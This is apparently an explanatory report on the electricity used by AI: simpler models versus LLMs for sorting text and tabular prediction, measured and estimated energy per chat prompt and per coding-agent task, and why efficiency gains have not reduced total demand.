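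Many organisations already have labels because their staff have sorted the same kind of document for years. The German officials, for example, had assigned topics to the comments before Zschache and Hartwig began their study. When labels already exist, trying the older method takes almost no effort.

### Choosing smaller models worldwide

If people often use larger models than they need, switching to smaller ones could save a lot of electricity. To estimate how much, da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, selected the kinds of task that account for 97% of downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These tasks include translation, speech recognition and text generation. For each, they found a public ranking of models.

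From each ranking they picked an efficient model, the one with the highest score per parameter among those within 5% of the top score. Four tasks had no such model, so for those they accepted a larger drop in score, up to 18.2%. They measured the energy use of some models and estimated the rest from the number of parameters. Then they calculated how energy use would change if everyone using a larger model switched to the efficient one.

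The estimated saving was 27.8% of the energy AI uses for inference, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025. Savings on individual tasks ranged from 1% to 98%. Average scores would rise by 4%, because many popular models are old and score lower than newer, smaller ones. If everyone used the top-scoring model instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

The 27.8% depends on how much people use each model, which nobody outside the companies knows. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated use from monthly downloads, but one download can lead to a billion runs at a company or an afternoon's trial by a student. For models that can't be downloaded, such as GPT-4, they used visits to the provider's website, which miss all the software that calls the model directly. The terawatt-hour figure is even less certain, because it comes from applying the percentage to a 2024 forecast of data-centre growth.

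Estimating energy use from the number of parameters adds another error. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) found that this number can be a poor guide. In the German tests, Jamba Mini 1.5 had nearly three quarters as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but used about a quarter of the energy on film reviews.

The comparison between the efficient model and the top-scoring one is more reliable, because within a task it does not depend on downloads. Switching to the efficient model would save 81% of the energy in speech recognition and 70% in image classification, but only 18% in image generation, where it is nearly as large as the top-scoring model. In forecasting, a model with 616,000 parameters scored about as well as one with 14 million and used a fourteenth of the energy. All of these models are neural networks,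 so the estimate does not cover replacing an LLM with something as simple as logistic regression.

### Tables of data

Banks, hospitals and factories make many predictions from tables instead of text. For these predictions, the main new rivals to gradient-boosted trees are pretrained networks much smaller than LLMs. The best-known example is TabPFN, a transformer that the company Prior Labs trains on a huge collection of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version released in May 2026 has 53 to 58 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a small LLM.

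Boosted trees, the older method, no longer have a clear lead in accuracy. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 small and medium-sized datasets and found that neural networks, including pretrained ones, matched or outperformed boosted trees. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beats every other model on the same benchmark, including boosted trees that had been tuned at length.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a broader test, gave more mixed results, even though some of its researchers work at Prior Labs. It covered 142 datasets and used the version before TabPFN-3. The pretrained models did as well as or better than the others on most tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventionally trained networks did better on larger tables and on predictions for groups missing from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3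 scored higher than XGBoost on four medical datasets and lower on four others. Most of the differences were tiny, but XGBoost was clearly ahead on two large sets of intensive-care records.

Few studies of these models measure energy, but running times allow a rough estimate. *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026), which describes a faster competitor, reports that TabPFN-3 took 0.64 seconds to make predictions for 1,000 rows on one H100. At 1,000 watts, that is 0.18 Wh. On the laptop that Santos and colleagues used, XGBoost needed about 0.00001 Wh for a few hundred rows, which is thousands of times less energy per row. Even so, TabPFN-3's electricity for a million rows would cost about 3 cents.

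Unlike TabPFN, trees usually need tuning. The bank's search through 200 settings used about 330 Wh. TabPFN-3 takes 0.87 seconds per 1,000 rows to process a table of past cases, so processing the bank's 100,000 loans would use about 24 Wh, or more if the time per row rises with the size of the table. The bank might have to assess more than a million new loans before the trees' lower energy use per prediction made up for the search. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), a study of explosives and similar substances, likewise reports that TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and train XGBoost.

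An older method can even use more energy in total than a newer one. *TS2TabPFN* (2026) compared a TabPFN-based method with an established combination of classifiers that runs on ordinary processors. On one set of heart recordings, the older method used 102.76 Wh and the new one used 1.66 Wh. The new method drew up to three times as much power but finished far sooner.

### How to choose

Zschache and Hartwig advise public offices to try a simple model first and move to an LLM only if it does clearly better. They have large, repetitive jobs in mind. For a few thousand texts, the LLM's electricity costs less than the time spent thinking about it. A rule for sorting text that takes volume into account could run as follows:

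1. Label about 200 texts by hand and keep them for testing, because any method can fail unexpectedly.
2. For up to roughly 10,000 texts, use a small LLM if it passes the test. Even at the rate of Llama 3.1 70B, the electricity would cost about 30 cents.
3. For larger jobs, train logistic regression on embeddings with whatever other labels exist, and use it if it is accurate enough.
4. If it is not, test a small LLM and then a larger one, and compare the value of the additional correct answers with the extra cost. Leave reasoning models until last.
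5. If an LLM wins and the job runs to millions of texts, use it to label a few thousand and train a small model on those labels.

In the German tests, energy use rose almost in proportion to running time, so anyone without a power meter can estimate it by timing the runs. On the H100 cluster, energy use in watt-hours was about (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × running time in seconds.

In *Text2Graph*, Sarcinelli and Marcacini (2025) tested the last step of the rule. They had Llama 3.1 8B label a tenth of the texts in five datasets. A small network then spread these labels to the rest by linking texts with similar embeddings. They also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the LLM's labels. Having the LLM label every text was the most accurate approach overall, but both alternatives used much less energy and were often nearly as accurate. On news articles, having the LLM label a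 larger share raised the score by about 0.02 and more than quadrupled the energy use.

For the million news articles, Llama 3.1 70B could label 5,000 for about 0.85 kWh. Even at the higher figure for embeddings, a small model trained on those labels would sort the rest for another 0.15 kWh, for a total of about 1 kWh instead of 171. The small model would also learn the LLM's mistakes, and it cannot learn a category that is missing from the sample. In a set of financial news with 52 topics, 18 never appeared among the texts that Sarcinelli and Marcacini's LLM labelled. When many categories are rare, it is safer to have the LLM label more texts or to add examples of the rare ones by hand.

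## How much energy does one use of a frontier model take?

A short exchange with a chatbot takes a few tenths of a watt-hour, about as much as a ten-watt bulb uses in two minutes. A day's work with a coding agent takes somewhere between a few hundred and several thousand watt-hours. Google has measured the energy use of chat in its own data centres. Outsiders can only estimate the energy use of agents on commercial services from token counts, and the methods for converting tokens into electricity are disputed.

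### How Google measured a chat prompt

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They listed every model behind the app, including the smaller ones that route, rank and classify prompts, and identified the machines that ran each of them. They recorded the power these machines drew, added the building's overhead, and divided the energy used over a day or more by the number of prompts. The median text prompt came to 0.24 Wh:

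- 0.14 Wh for the accelerators while they were working
- 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory that support them
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic and breakdowns
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and power losses in the building

The estimate falls to 0.10 Wh when it includes only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt. Many earlier studies used a boundary about as narrow. Even the full figure leaves out training, external networks and users' devices.

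Google's published "median" is, unusually, the average energy per prompt for a single model. To find that model, Google ranked its models from lowest average to highest and went up the list until it had covered half of all prompts. Suppose 60% of prompts went to a light model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a heavy one averaging 3 Wh. The median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 1.34 Wh. Google has not published the actual share of prompts each model handles or the mean across all prompts.

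Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, can pull the mean far from the energy most prompts use. The median is suitable for describing a typical prompt, but estimating a total requires the mean. In the usage model from *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026), the median request takes 0.297 Wh, the mean is 0.797 Wh, and one request in a hundred takes more than 8.6 Wh. With these figures, an institution that multiplied its number of requests by the median would plan for little more than a third of the electricity it needed.

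The Google figure is also old for this field. Google reported that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

### Other figures for chat

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the figure was calculated, so people outside OpenAI cannot tell whether it includes energy used by idle machines or cooling, or whether "average" means the mean.

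*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates energy per query from the power draw of servers and the speed at which they produce tokens. For models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, the median estimate is 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the estimates fall between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The paper concludes that widely cited earlier figures were 4 to 20 times too high, including a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT prompt.

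Epoch AI's more recent figure, which Ostrovsky gave in July 2026, is 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it does not contradict the lower figures. That share depends heavily on how much people use the model before its developer retires it, which no developer publishes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a proposed accounting method from the climate software company Watershed, assumes a lifetime total of 100 trillion tokens. On that assumption, the 310 GWh used for Grok 4's final training run would add 1.6 Wh to a 500-token exchange, or 0.16 Wh if the total were a quadrillion tokens.

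These sources agree that ordinary chat takes less than a watt-hour to answer. They don't support a finer ranking of Gemini against ChatGPT.

### Why some answers take far more

An LLM handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens together. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory again for each token.

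Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, generating each token requires fetching 54 gigabytes from memory. Handling one request at a time, the server generated about 48 tokens a second, fetching about 2.6 trillion bytes a second. The GPUs spent most of their time and electricity moving this data. The arithmetic came to only 2.6 trillion operations a second, less than 0.3% of the peak speed of a single H100.

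Output tokens take more energy than input tokens. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests default values of 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens for a large cloud company. Watershed derived these values from Google's figure by assuming a prompt of about 500 tokens, so they are not an independent check on that figure.

Energy use rises almost in proportion to the length of the answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an answer 15 times the usual length takes 13 times the energy, or 3.91 Wh. If one answer in ten were that long, the average energy per request would more than double, from 0.31 to 0.67 Wh.

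Reasoning models write especially long answers, much of which the user often never sees. Luo and colleagues gave their model problems from a mathematics competition. With reasoning on, it wrote an average of 10,506 tokens per problem and the server used 87 Wh. With reasoning off, it wrote 5,991 tokens and the server used 50 Wh. The energy per token was almost identical, so the increase came from the additional text. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a benchmark with a much larger gap, in which reasoning models used about 30 times as much energy as ordinary ones. The gap in Luo's test was smaller partly because the model still wrote pages of working with reasoning off.

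Once the chips have fetched the parameters, they can use them for many people's requests at the same time, which engineers call batching. When Luo and colleagues raised the load from 1 to 16 requests a second, the server's power draw rose by only 16%, from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, while its output nearly quadrupled. The energy per output token fell from 2,955 millijoules to 920, which is about a quarter of a watt-hour per 1,000 tokens. On the mathematics problems, which the server handled one at a time, each token took about 29,800 millijoules, 32 times as much as at 16 requests a second.

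Batching saves energy only during decoding. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) reports measurements of two small models on older Nvidia chips. The decoding energy per token fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of requests in a batch, until it reached a small minimum. The prefill energy per token did not change, because prefill already processes many tokens at once.

Benchmarks that send one request at a time therefore give figures well above those of a busy service. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, John Bistline of Watershed estimated the emissions from an imaginary company's AI use in several ways. The estimate based on such a benchmark was 54 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the most detailed method gave 3 to 4 tonnes. Providers can't make batches as large as they like, though, because users wait longer when many requests share a chip.

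**Context length.** For every token already in the conversation, the model stores numbers that attention needs in a key-value cache. This saves the model from processing the earlier text again, but the chips must still read the cache each time they write a new token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, so 100,000 tokens take up about 33 gigabytes.

Batching does little to reduce the energy used to read the cache. The 16 requests in a batch share one read of the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters, which comes to about 9 gigabytes per request. But the 33-gigabyte cache belongs to a single conversation, and another request can share in reading it only if it begins with the same text.

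Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the energy that GPUs use and checked it against 13 models in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*. They calculated that an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one because its context is much longer. Reusing the cache removes 93% of the energy for prefill, the stage that processes the input, but the request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one. The models they tested are fairly conventional. Some newer designs compress the cache, which should reduce the extra energy that long contexts take.

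**Idle hardware.** Chips draw power even when idle, so the energy per answer rises when they handle fewer requests. Idle machines made up about a tenth of Google's figure. That share could easily be much higher for a company that keeps its own server for a small staff.

### One agent on one server

An agent carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent might search a program's files, read some of them, change a few lines, run the tests and start again if they fail. After every step, the software sends the model the whole record so far, including the latest result. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* estimates that a single request takes anywhere from 5 to more than 50 model calls.

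Luo and colleagues had their model work on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, so a task lasted about 35 minutes. Each output token took 58.4 joules, 63 times as much as when the server was fully loaded.

The mathematics results indicate that most of that factor comes from handling one request at a time, which accounts for a factor of about 32 if differences in the kind of text matter little. The remaining factor of two comes from the agent's lengthening context and from pauses while its tools run. During those pauses, the two GPUs' power draw fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs kept running.

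Measuring only the GPUs would have missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy use across the three kinds of work. The CPUs used nearly a quarter of the server's energy during the coding tasks, and fans and power conversion losses accounted for much of the other non-GPU use. The non-GPU share depends on the machine. At Google, equipment other than the accelerators used 30% of the energy of active machines. Luo's figures also exclude cooling for the building.

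The 830 Wh figure is a sound measurement, but it comes from a server working for one agent, so it is a poor guide to a commercial service. A provider batches requests from many customers, and its chips process other requests while one agent waits for its tests to finish. The average task produced about 51,000 output tokens, which would take only 13 Wh at the fully loaded server's energy use per token. That estimate is too low because the server reached this rate on ordinary chats with much shorter contexts. For a model of this size, a busy service probably uses between 13 and 830 Wh per task. Frontier models are usually larger, which raises the figure, though they run on more efficient equipment.

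There is also no standard amount of computing for an agent task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and nearly all of them were input. Token use could differ by a factor of up to 30 between two runs on the same problem, although a factor of two was more typical.

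Using more tokens did not reliably produce better work. Accuracy rose slightly between the run that used the fewest tokens and the one that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. They also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of the models could solve, apparently because they failed to detect when to stop. Agents therefore waste some of the energy they use, and better agents could avoid this.

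### Counting a heavy user's tokens

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records every model call and its token count on the user's computer. Several users have tried to estimate from these records how much electricity the calls used.

Couch (2026), a software developer who often runs two or three agents at once, estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a median session used 41 Wh and a median working day 1,300 Wh. To convert tokens to energy, he started from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), which estimated that a question with 100,000 input tokens used almost 40 Wh on an older OpenAI model. He then divided the energy among the types of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices.

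As a rough check, Couch scaled up the estimate for his own use to match Anthropic's revenue at the time, about $10 billion a year. This implied that answering all its customers took an average of 85 megawatts. An Epoch AI researcher had estimated at least 80 megawatts. The agreement rules out a gross overestimate, but since 80 megawatts is a minimum, Couch's figure could still be much too low.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that his own use of Claude Code over eight weeks took about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens. His estimate comes to 3 kWh a day, or about 150 Wh per prompt. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the same prompts would have used 0.3 kWh in total.

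About 96% of the tokens were cached: text that the model had processed before and read again at the next step. Only 0.4% were output. With the default values from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, and cached tokens at a tenth of the energy of new input, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

- 3.07 billion cached tokens at 0.032 Wh per 1,000 take 98 kWh.
- 115 million new input tokens at 0.32 Wh per 1,000 take 37 kWh.
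- 13 million output tokens at 0.96 Wh per 1,000 take 12 kWh.
- Multiplying the sum by 1.1 for the building gives 162 kWh.

Two thirds of the total depends on the energy used per cached token, which no provider has published. Hausfather assumed it was 10% of the energy used per normal input token, because Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens. The total falls to 65 kWh if the ratio is 1% and rises to 324 kWh if it is 25%. Hausfather's published range is nearly the same.

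Hausfather also tried two other conversion methods, one of them Couch's, and all the results fell within the range. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both methods infer energy from prices and count a cached token as about a tenth of a new input token. Prices also reflect what customers will pay and what competitors charge.

Tokens are easy to overcount. Claude Code's log repeats a response's token count for each part of the response, so adding up the lines overstates the total by a factor of 2.2. Hausfather used Claude to help with the analysis, and Claude's first answer was double the true number because it had also counted stored copies of the files.

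### Ten kilowatt-hours or 250?

The energy use of cached tokens is more uncertain than Hausfather's range suggests. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer. The record covers 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens, of which 94.8% were cached. They applied two energy estimators to this record, and one gave about 10 kWh while the other gave about 250 kWh.

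The lower figure comes from EcoLogits, a public tool that calculates energy from the output alone, so its estimate for a given answer is about the same whether the model has read one page or a thousand. The second estimator, which the researchers built themselves, adds the energy of processing new input and of reading the cache for every output token.

One typical request had 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. EcoLogits estimated its energy use at 0.71 Wh, and the second estimator at 11.5 Wh. When the researchers treated the cached tokens as if the model had to process them again, the figure rose to 30.1 Wh.

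Cached tokens explain most of the gap. Without them, the second estimator gave 37 kWh for the ten weeks, still nearly four times the EcoLogits figure. The two estimators also calculate GPU energy differently.

Nobody has checked either estimator against metered energy at such context lengths. The researchers' formula matched measurements for requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, but the contexts in this record were more than a hundred times longer. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of its models, and the second estimator's result ranged from 105 to 585 kWh depending on the size assumed.

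Vartziotis and colleagues have some evidence for their approach. In tests on three open-weight models, the time to write each token grew almost linearly with the length of the context, as the formula assumes. This shows that a long context slows the models down, but not how much energy it uses. Using a measured value for the energy an H100 needs to read its memory could cut the lower bound from 105 to 33 kWh, and the researchers place their own results towards the high end of what is plausible.

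Applying the method listed in the previous section to this engineer's tokens gives 54 kWh, with a range of 24 to 104 kWh as the rate for cached tokens rises from 1% to 25%. The EcoLogits estimate is almost certainly too low, because reading millions of tokens must use some energy. A total of some tens of kilowatt-hours, perhaps a little over a hundred, looks more likely than either headline figure. Only a provider that meters its own machines could determine the actual total.

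If the second estimator is right, the engineer could have cut the total by up to 61% by starting a new session for every task, because the context grew more than fivefold over an average long session. By the EcoLogits method, this would have saved nothing. The real saving would be smaller than 61%, because an agent starting a new session has to look up some of the information it lost.

### From sorting a text to a day with an agent

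The figures below differ in what they cover, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Only the figure from Ostrovsky includes training.

| Use | Energy | What the figure covers | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a news article with logistic regression on embeddings | 0.00001–0.00015 Wh | Chips and memory | The run was too short to measure well |
| Sorting the same article with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 Wh | Chips and memory | Probably too high for a busy service |
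| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Servers, idle machines and building | Measured, but the mean is unknown |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | No published method |
| Short message to a free chatbot, 2026 (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Answering plus a share of development | The share depends on lifetime use |
| Very long answer (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 Wh | Servers and building | Middle half of estimates: 2.2–7.1 Wh |
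| One model call by an agent with a long context (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 0.7 or 11.5 Wh | Servers and building | Two estimators, neither checked at this length |
| Median coding session (Couch; Hausfather) | 41 Wh; 600 Wh | Data centre | Hausfather's range is 250–1,200 Wh, and his sessions were much longer |
| One software task on a lone server (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | Whole server, without cooling | Measured, but no batching |
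| A day of agent use (Couch; Hausfather) | 1,300 Wh; 3,000 Wh | Data centre | Hausfather's range is 1,200–5,900 Wh |
| A working day of agent use (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 190 or 4,900 Wh | Servers and building | The treatment of cached tokens |

### Is personal use negligible?

Two writers have done much to persuade the public that a single use takes little energy. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist, writes in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) that 100 prompts, at 0.24 Wh each, use as much electricity as 15 minutes of television. Andy Masley argues in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that chatbots don't meaningfully raise a person's carbon footprint, and that worrying about them distracts from driving, meat and fossil-fuel power stations.

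Hausfather accepts their numbers for chat but objects that software engineers and scientists increasingly use agents, and that a figure per prompt is almost useless for estimating how much energy they use. His own use, 3 kWh a day, is about a tenth of an average American household's. Couch, who uses less than half as much as Hausfather, compares his use to running a second refrigerator.

The two sides are closer than this makes them sound. Masley limits his claim to an individual's use of chatbots and expects AI to become a problem in future. Ritchie estimated the electricity use of a hypothetical heavy user who makes 24 agent requests a day, and Hausfather quotes that estimate as 2.4 kWh, close to his own. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whom the advice is for. More than 90% of American AI users have free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky. "Negligible" is accurate for them but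 not for someone who runs several agents all day, at least as a description of electricity use.

A small group of heavy users can use as much energy as everyone else together. A billion people each sending ten ordinary prompts a day, at 0.3 Wh per prompt, would draw an average of 125 megawatts, and so would a million people using AI the way Hausfather does.

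## Why has greater efficiency not reduced the total?

The electricity that AI uses to do work for people is the product of three numbers:

energy = number of tasks × tokens per task × energy per token

Engineers have steeply cut the energy used per token, but the number of requests and the number of tokens per request have grown by more. For images and video, "tokens" here means an equivalent amount of computation. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, though this figure also includes training.

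### Energy per token

Newer chips perform more operations per watt-hour, partly because their transistors are smaller and partly because designers devote more of the chip to multiplication. In the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) put the gain for leading chips at 30–40% a year and say it is gradually slowing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a gain of 34% a year for whole systems, almost all of it from the chips. There is little left to gain from more efficient buildings. In *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) report an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so removing all the remaining overhead would save only 8% of their energy.

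Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) puts one access to a chip's external memory at about 6,000 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. This is why lower-precision numbers save so much energy. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has a trillion parameters. They take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 500 at 4 bits, so the chips move a quarter as much data each time they read the 4-bit model. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, and the rounding can make answers slightly worse.

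Kimi K2.6 is also a mixture-of-experts model and uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size would need 31 times as much arithmetic, but the actual saving is smaller because a somewhat smaller dense model could do the job equally well. Vahdat and Dean credit the design with a 10- to 100-fold reduction in computation and data transfer, while Patterson and colleagues give a figure of 5- to 10-fold for efficient model designs in general. On a busy service, different users' tokens also use different experts, so the chips still read nearly all of the parameters.

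In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers, or the probabilities the large model gave to each possible next token. The probabilities are more informative because they also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good. Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distillation. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token, though someone has to train the large model first.

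Batching lets many users share each reading of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

- Reading the parameters once for every output token takes 0.87 seconds in total, however many users share the reading.
- Each user adds half a millisecond for reading the cache.
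- Each user also adds 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, which the chips can do while they read.

With one user, the rack produces 1,000 tokens in 0.87 seconds. With 870 users, it produces 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, about 580 times as many per second. Above 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so adding users no longer increases the number of tokens per second. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users. Real racks are slower than this calculation implies, and Epoch AI lowered its final estimate of their output by more than a third after comparing it with test results.

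Many providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a system's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

### How fast is it falling?

Published rates of improvement range from 40% a year to several hundredfold, mainly because they measure different things.

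Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. This figure is based on operations in one number format, not on running a model, so it excludes all savings from software. For software, Spencer and Singh cite research showing that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying this by the improvement in chips gives roughly a fourfold annual reduction in the energy needed for that training.

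The IEA itself estimates a much faster fall in energy per task, of "at least an order of magnitude annually". Batching, caching and other improvements in running the models could explain part of the difference, and providers may also be using smaller models to answer the same kind of question.

The energy used by Gemini's median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, but this comparison doesn't hold the model or the prompt fixed. Vahdat and Dean say that the answers improved over the year, so in that respect the figure understates the progress. They also note that the figure depends on which models Google offers and how people use them. Because of how Google defines the median, moving most prompts to a lighter model would lower it sharply even if the remaining prompts used as much energy as before. The figure is a poor basis for a forecast because it covers only one company's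 product over one year.

A comparison from Nvidia does keep the model the same. It uses a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and measures how many a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia's older H200 system ran 2,600 agents per megawatt and its GB300 system ran 61,400, so each agent's share of the power fell from 385 watts to 16. The gain is far larger than the two-year doubling would suggest, probably because the newer system links 72 chips together and can hold much bigger batches. Nvidia sells both systems, and the ratio could be quite different at another speed.

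| Rate | What it measures | Is capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (Epoch AI) | Operations per watt-hour on leading chips | No model involved |
| 2.8-fold a year (Spencer and Singh) | Computation for a given performance | Yes |
| At least tenfold a year (IEA) | Energy per task | Not strictly, since the model can change |
| 33-fold in one year (Vahdat and Dean) | Energy of the median Gemini prompt | No |
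| 24-fold between two systems (NVIDIA) | Agents per megawatt | Yes, the same model |
| 9- to 900-fold a year (Epoch AI) | Price for a given performance | Yes, but for price, not energy |

### Tokens per task

Spencer and Singh compare several ways of using one 70-billion-parameter model. A short text answer takes 0.05 Wh of GPU electricity, or 7.6 Wh with reasoning switched on. They estimate about 50 Wh for an agent that reasons and calls the model four to six times. Because the model is the same, nearly all of the thousandfold increase comes from processing more tokens. These figures are from benchmark conditions, and a busy service would use less in each case.

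Requests are also getting longer. Epoch AI cites data showing that requests average about 6,000 input tokens across all uses, compared with 25,000 for coding agents. According to Spencer and Singh, generating an image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much.

Suppose a chatbot answer takes 500 tokens at 0.6 milliwatt-hours each, or 0.3 Wh. Over the next few years, energy per token falls tenfold, to 0.06 milliwatt-hours, but the user starts giving the work to an agent that processes 50,000 tokens, a hundred times as many. The task now takes 3 Wh, which is 90% less than the 30 Wh it would have taken without the better technology but still ten times as much as before. If the number of tasks also triples, total energy use rises thirtyfold. Keeping it level would have required a 300-fold fall in energy per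 token.

The agent does more for its user than the chatbot did, so using more energy per task does not mean the technology has become less efficient at the same job.

Agents also remove a natural limit on demand, which is the time people have to read. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, observes that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Spencer and Singh calculate that ten billion chat queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Most of the capacity that companies are planning must therefore be for uses other than chat, such as training, video or agents. No company that has published energy figures per prompt has said how it will divide that capacity.

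### The number of tasks

ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled over the past year while their revenue grew fivefold. No one publishes a count of tasks, and the number of users is becoming a less useful guide to it because agents can start tasks without anyone asking.

Token counts combine the first two factors. Both Google's count and an estimate for all providers have been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the number of users tripled in a year, tokens per user more than tripled. Use by the heaviest users is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

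Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, so a tenfold rise in tokens would mean that energy per token fell nearly sevenfold. This estimate is rough because the electricity figure includes training, the periods don't match exactly, and a growing share of the tokens may be cached ones that take little energy. But it fits the evidence that efficiency improved rapidly, and it shows that total electricity use still rose because the number of tokens grew by more than efficiency did.

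### Did efficiency cause the growth?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the idea that greater efficiency meant lower consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." Better engines made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it. Economists now call it a rebound effect when extra use cancels some or all of a saving, and the Jevons paradox when consumption ends up higher than before.

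The argument needs two things, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025): a gain in efficiency and demand that responds to price. How strongly it responds decides the outcome. If efficiency improves by a factor g, the price falls by the same factor, and demand has a constant price elasticity ε, then:

change in use = g^ε, and change in energy = g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, use roughly triples and energy consumption falls by 68%, compared with 90% if use had stayed constant. At an elasticity of 1, use rises tenfold and energy consumption stays the same. At 1.5, use rises about 32-fold and energy consumption roughly triples.

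Nobody has a reliable value of ε for AI, and it probably differs between uses. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation in organisations, warns against treating the paradox as a law, because the result also depends on substitution and on other costs. If a programmer has to check everything an agent writes, cheaper tokens will raise use only until the programmer has no time to check more.

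The price of AI also depends less on energy than the price in Jevons's example did. Electricity was 5% to 13% of the estimated cost of Grok 4, so a chip that used less power but cost the same would hardly have lowered the total. Batching and smaller models save chip time as well as electricity, so they can lower prices much more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the chip performance a dollar buys has also grown by 49% a year since 2023.

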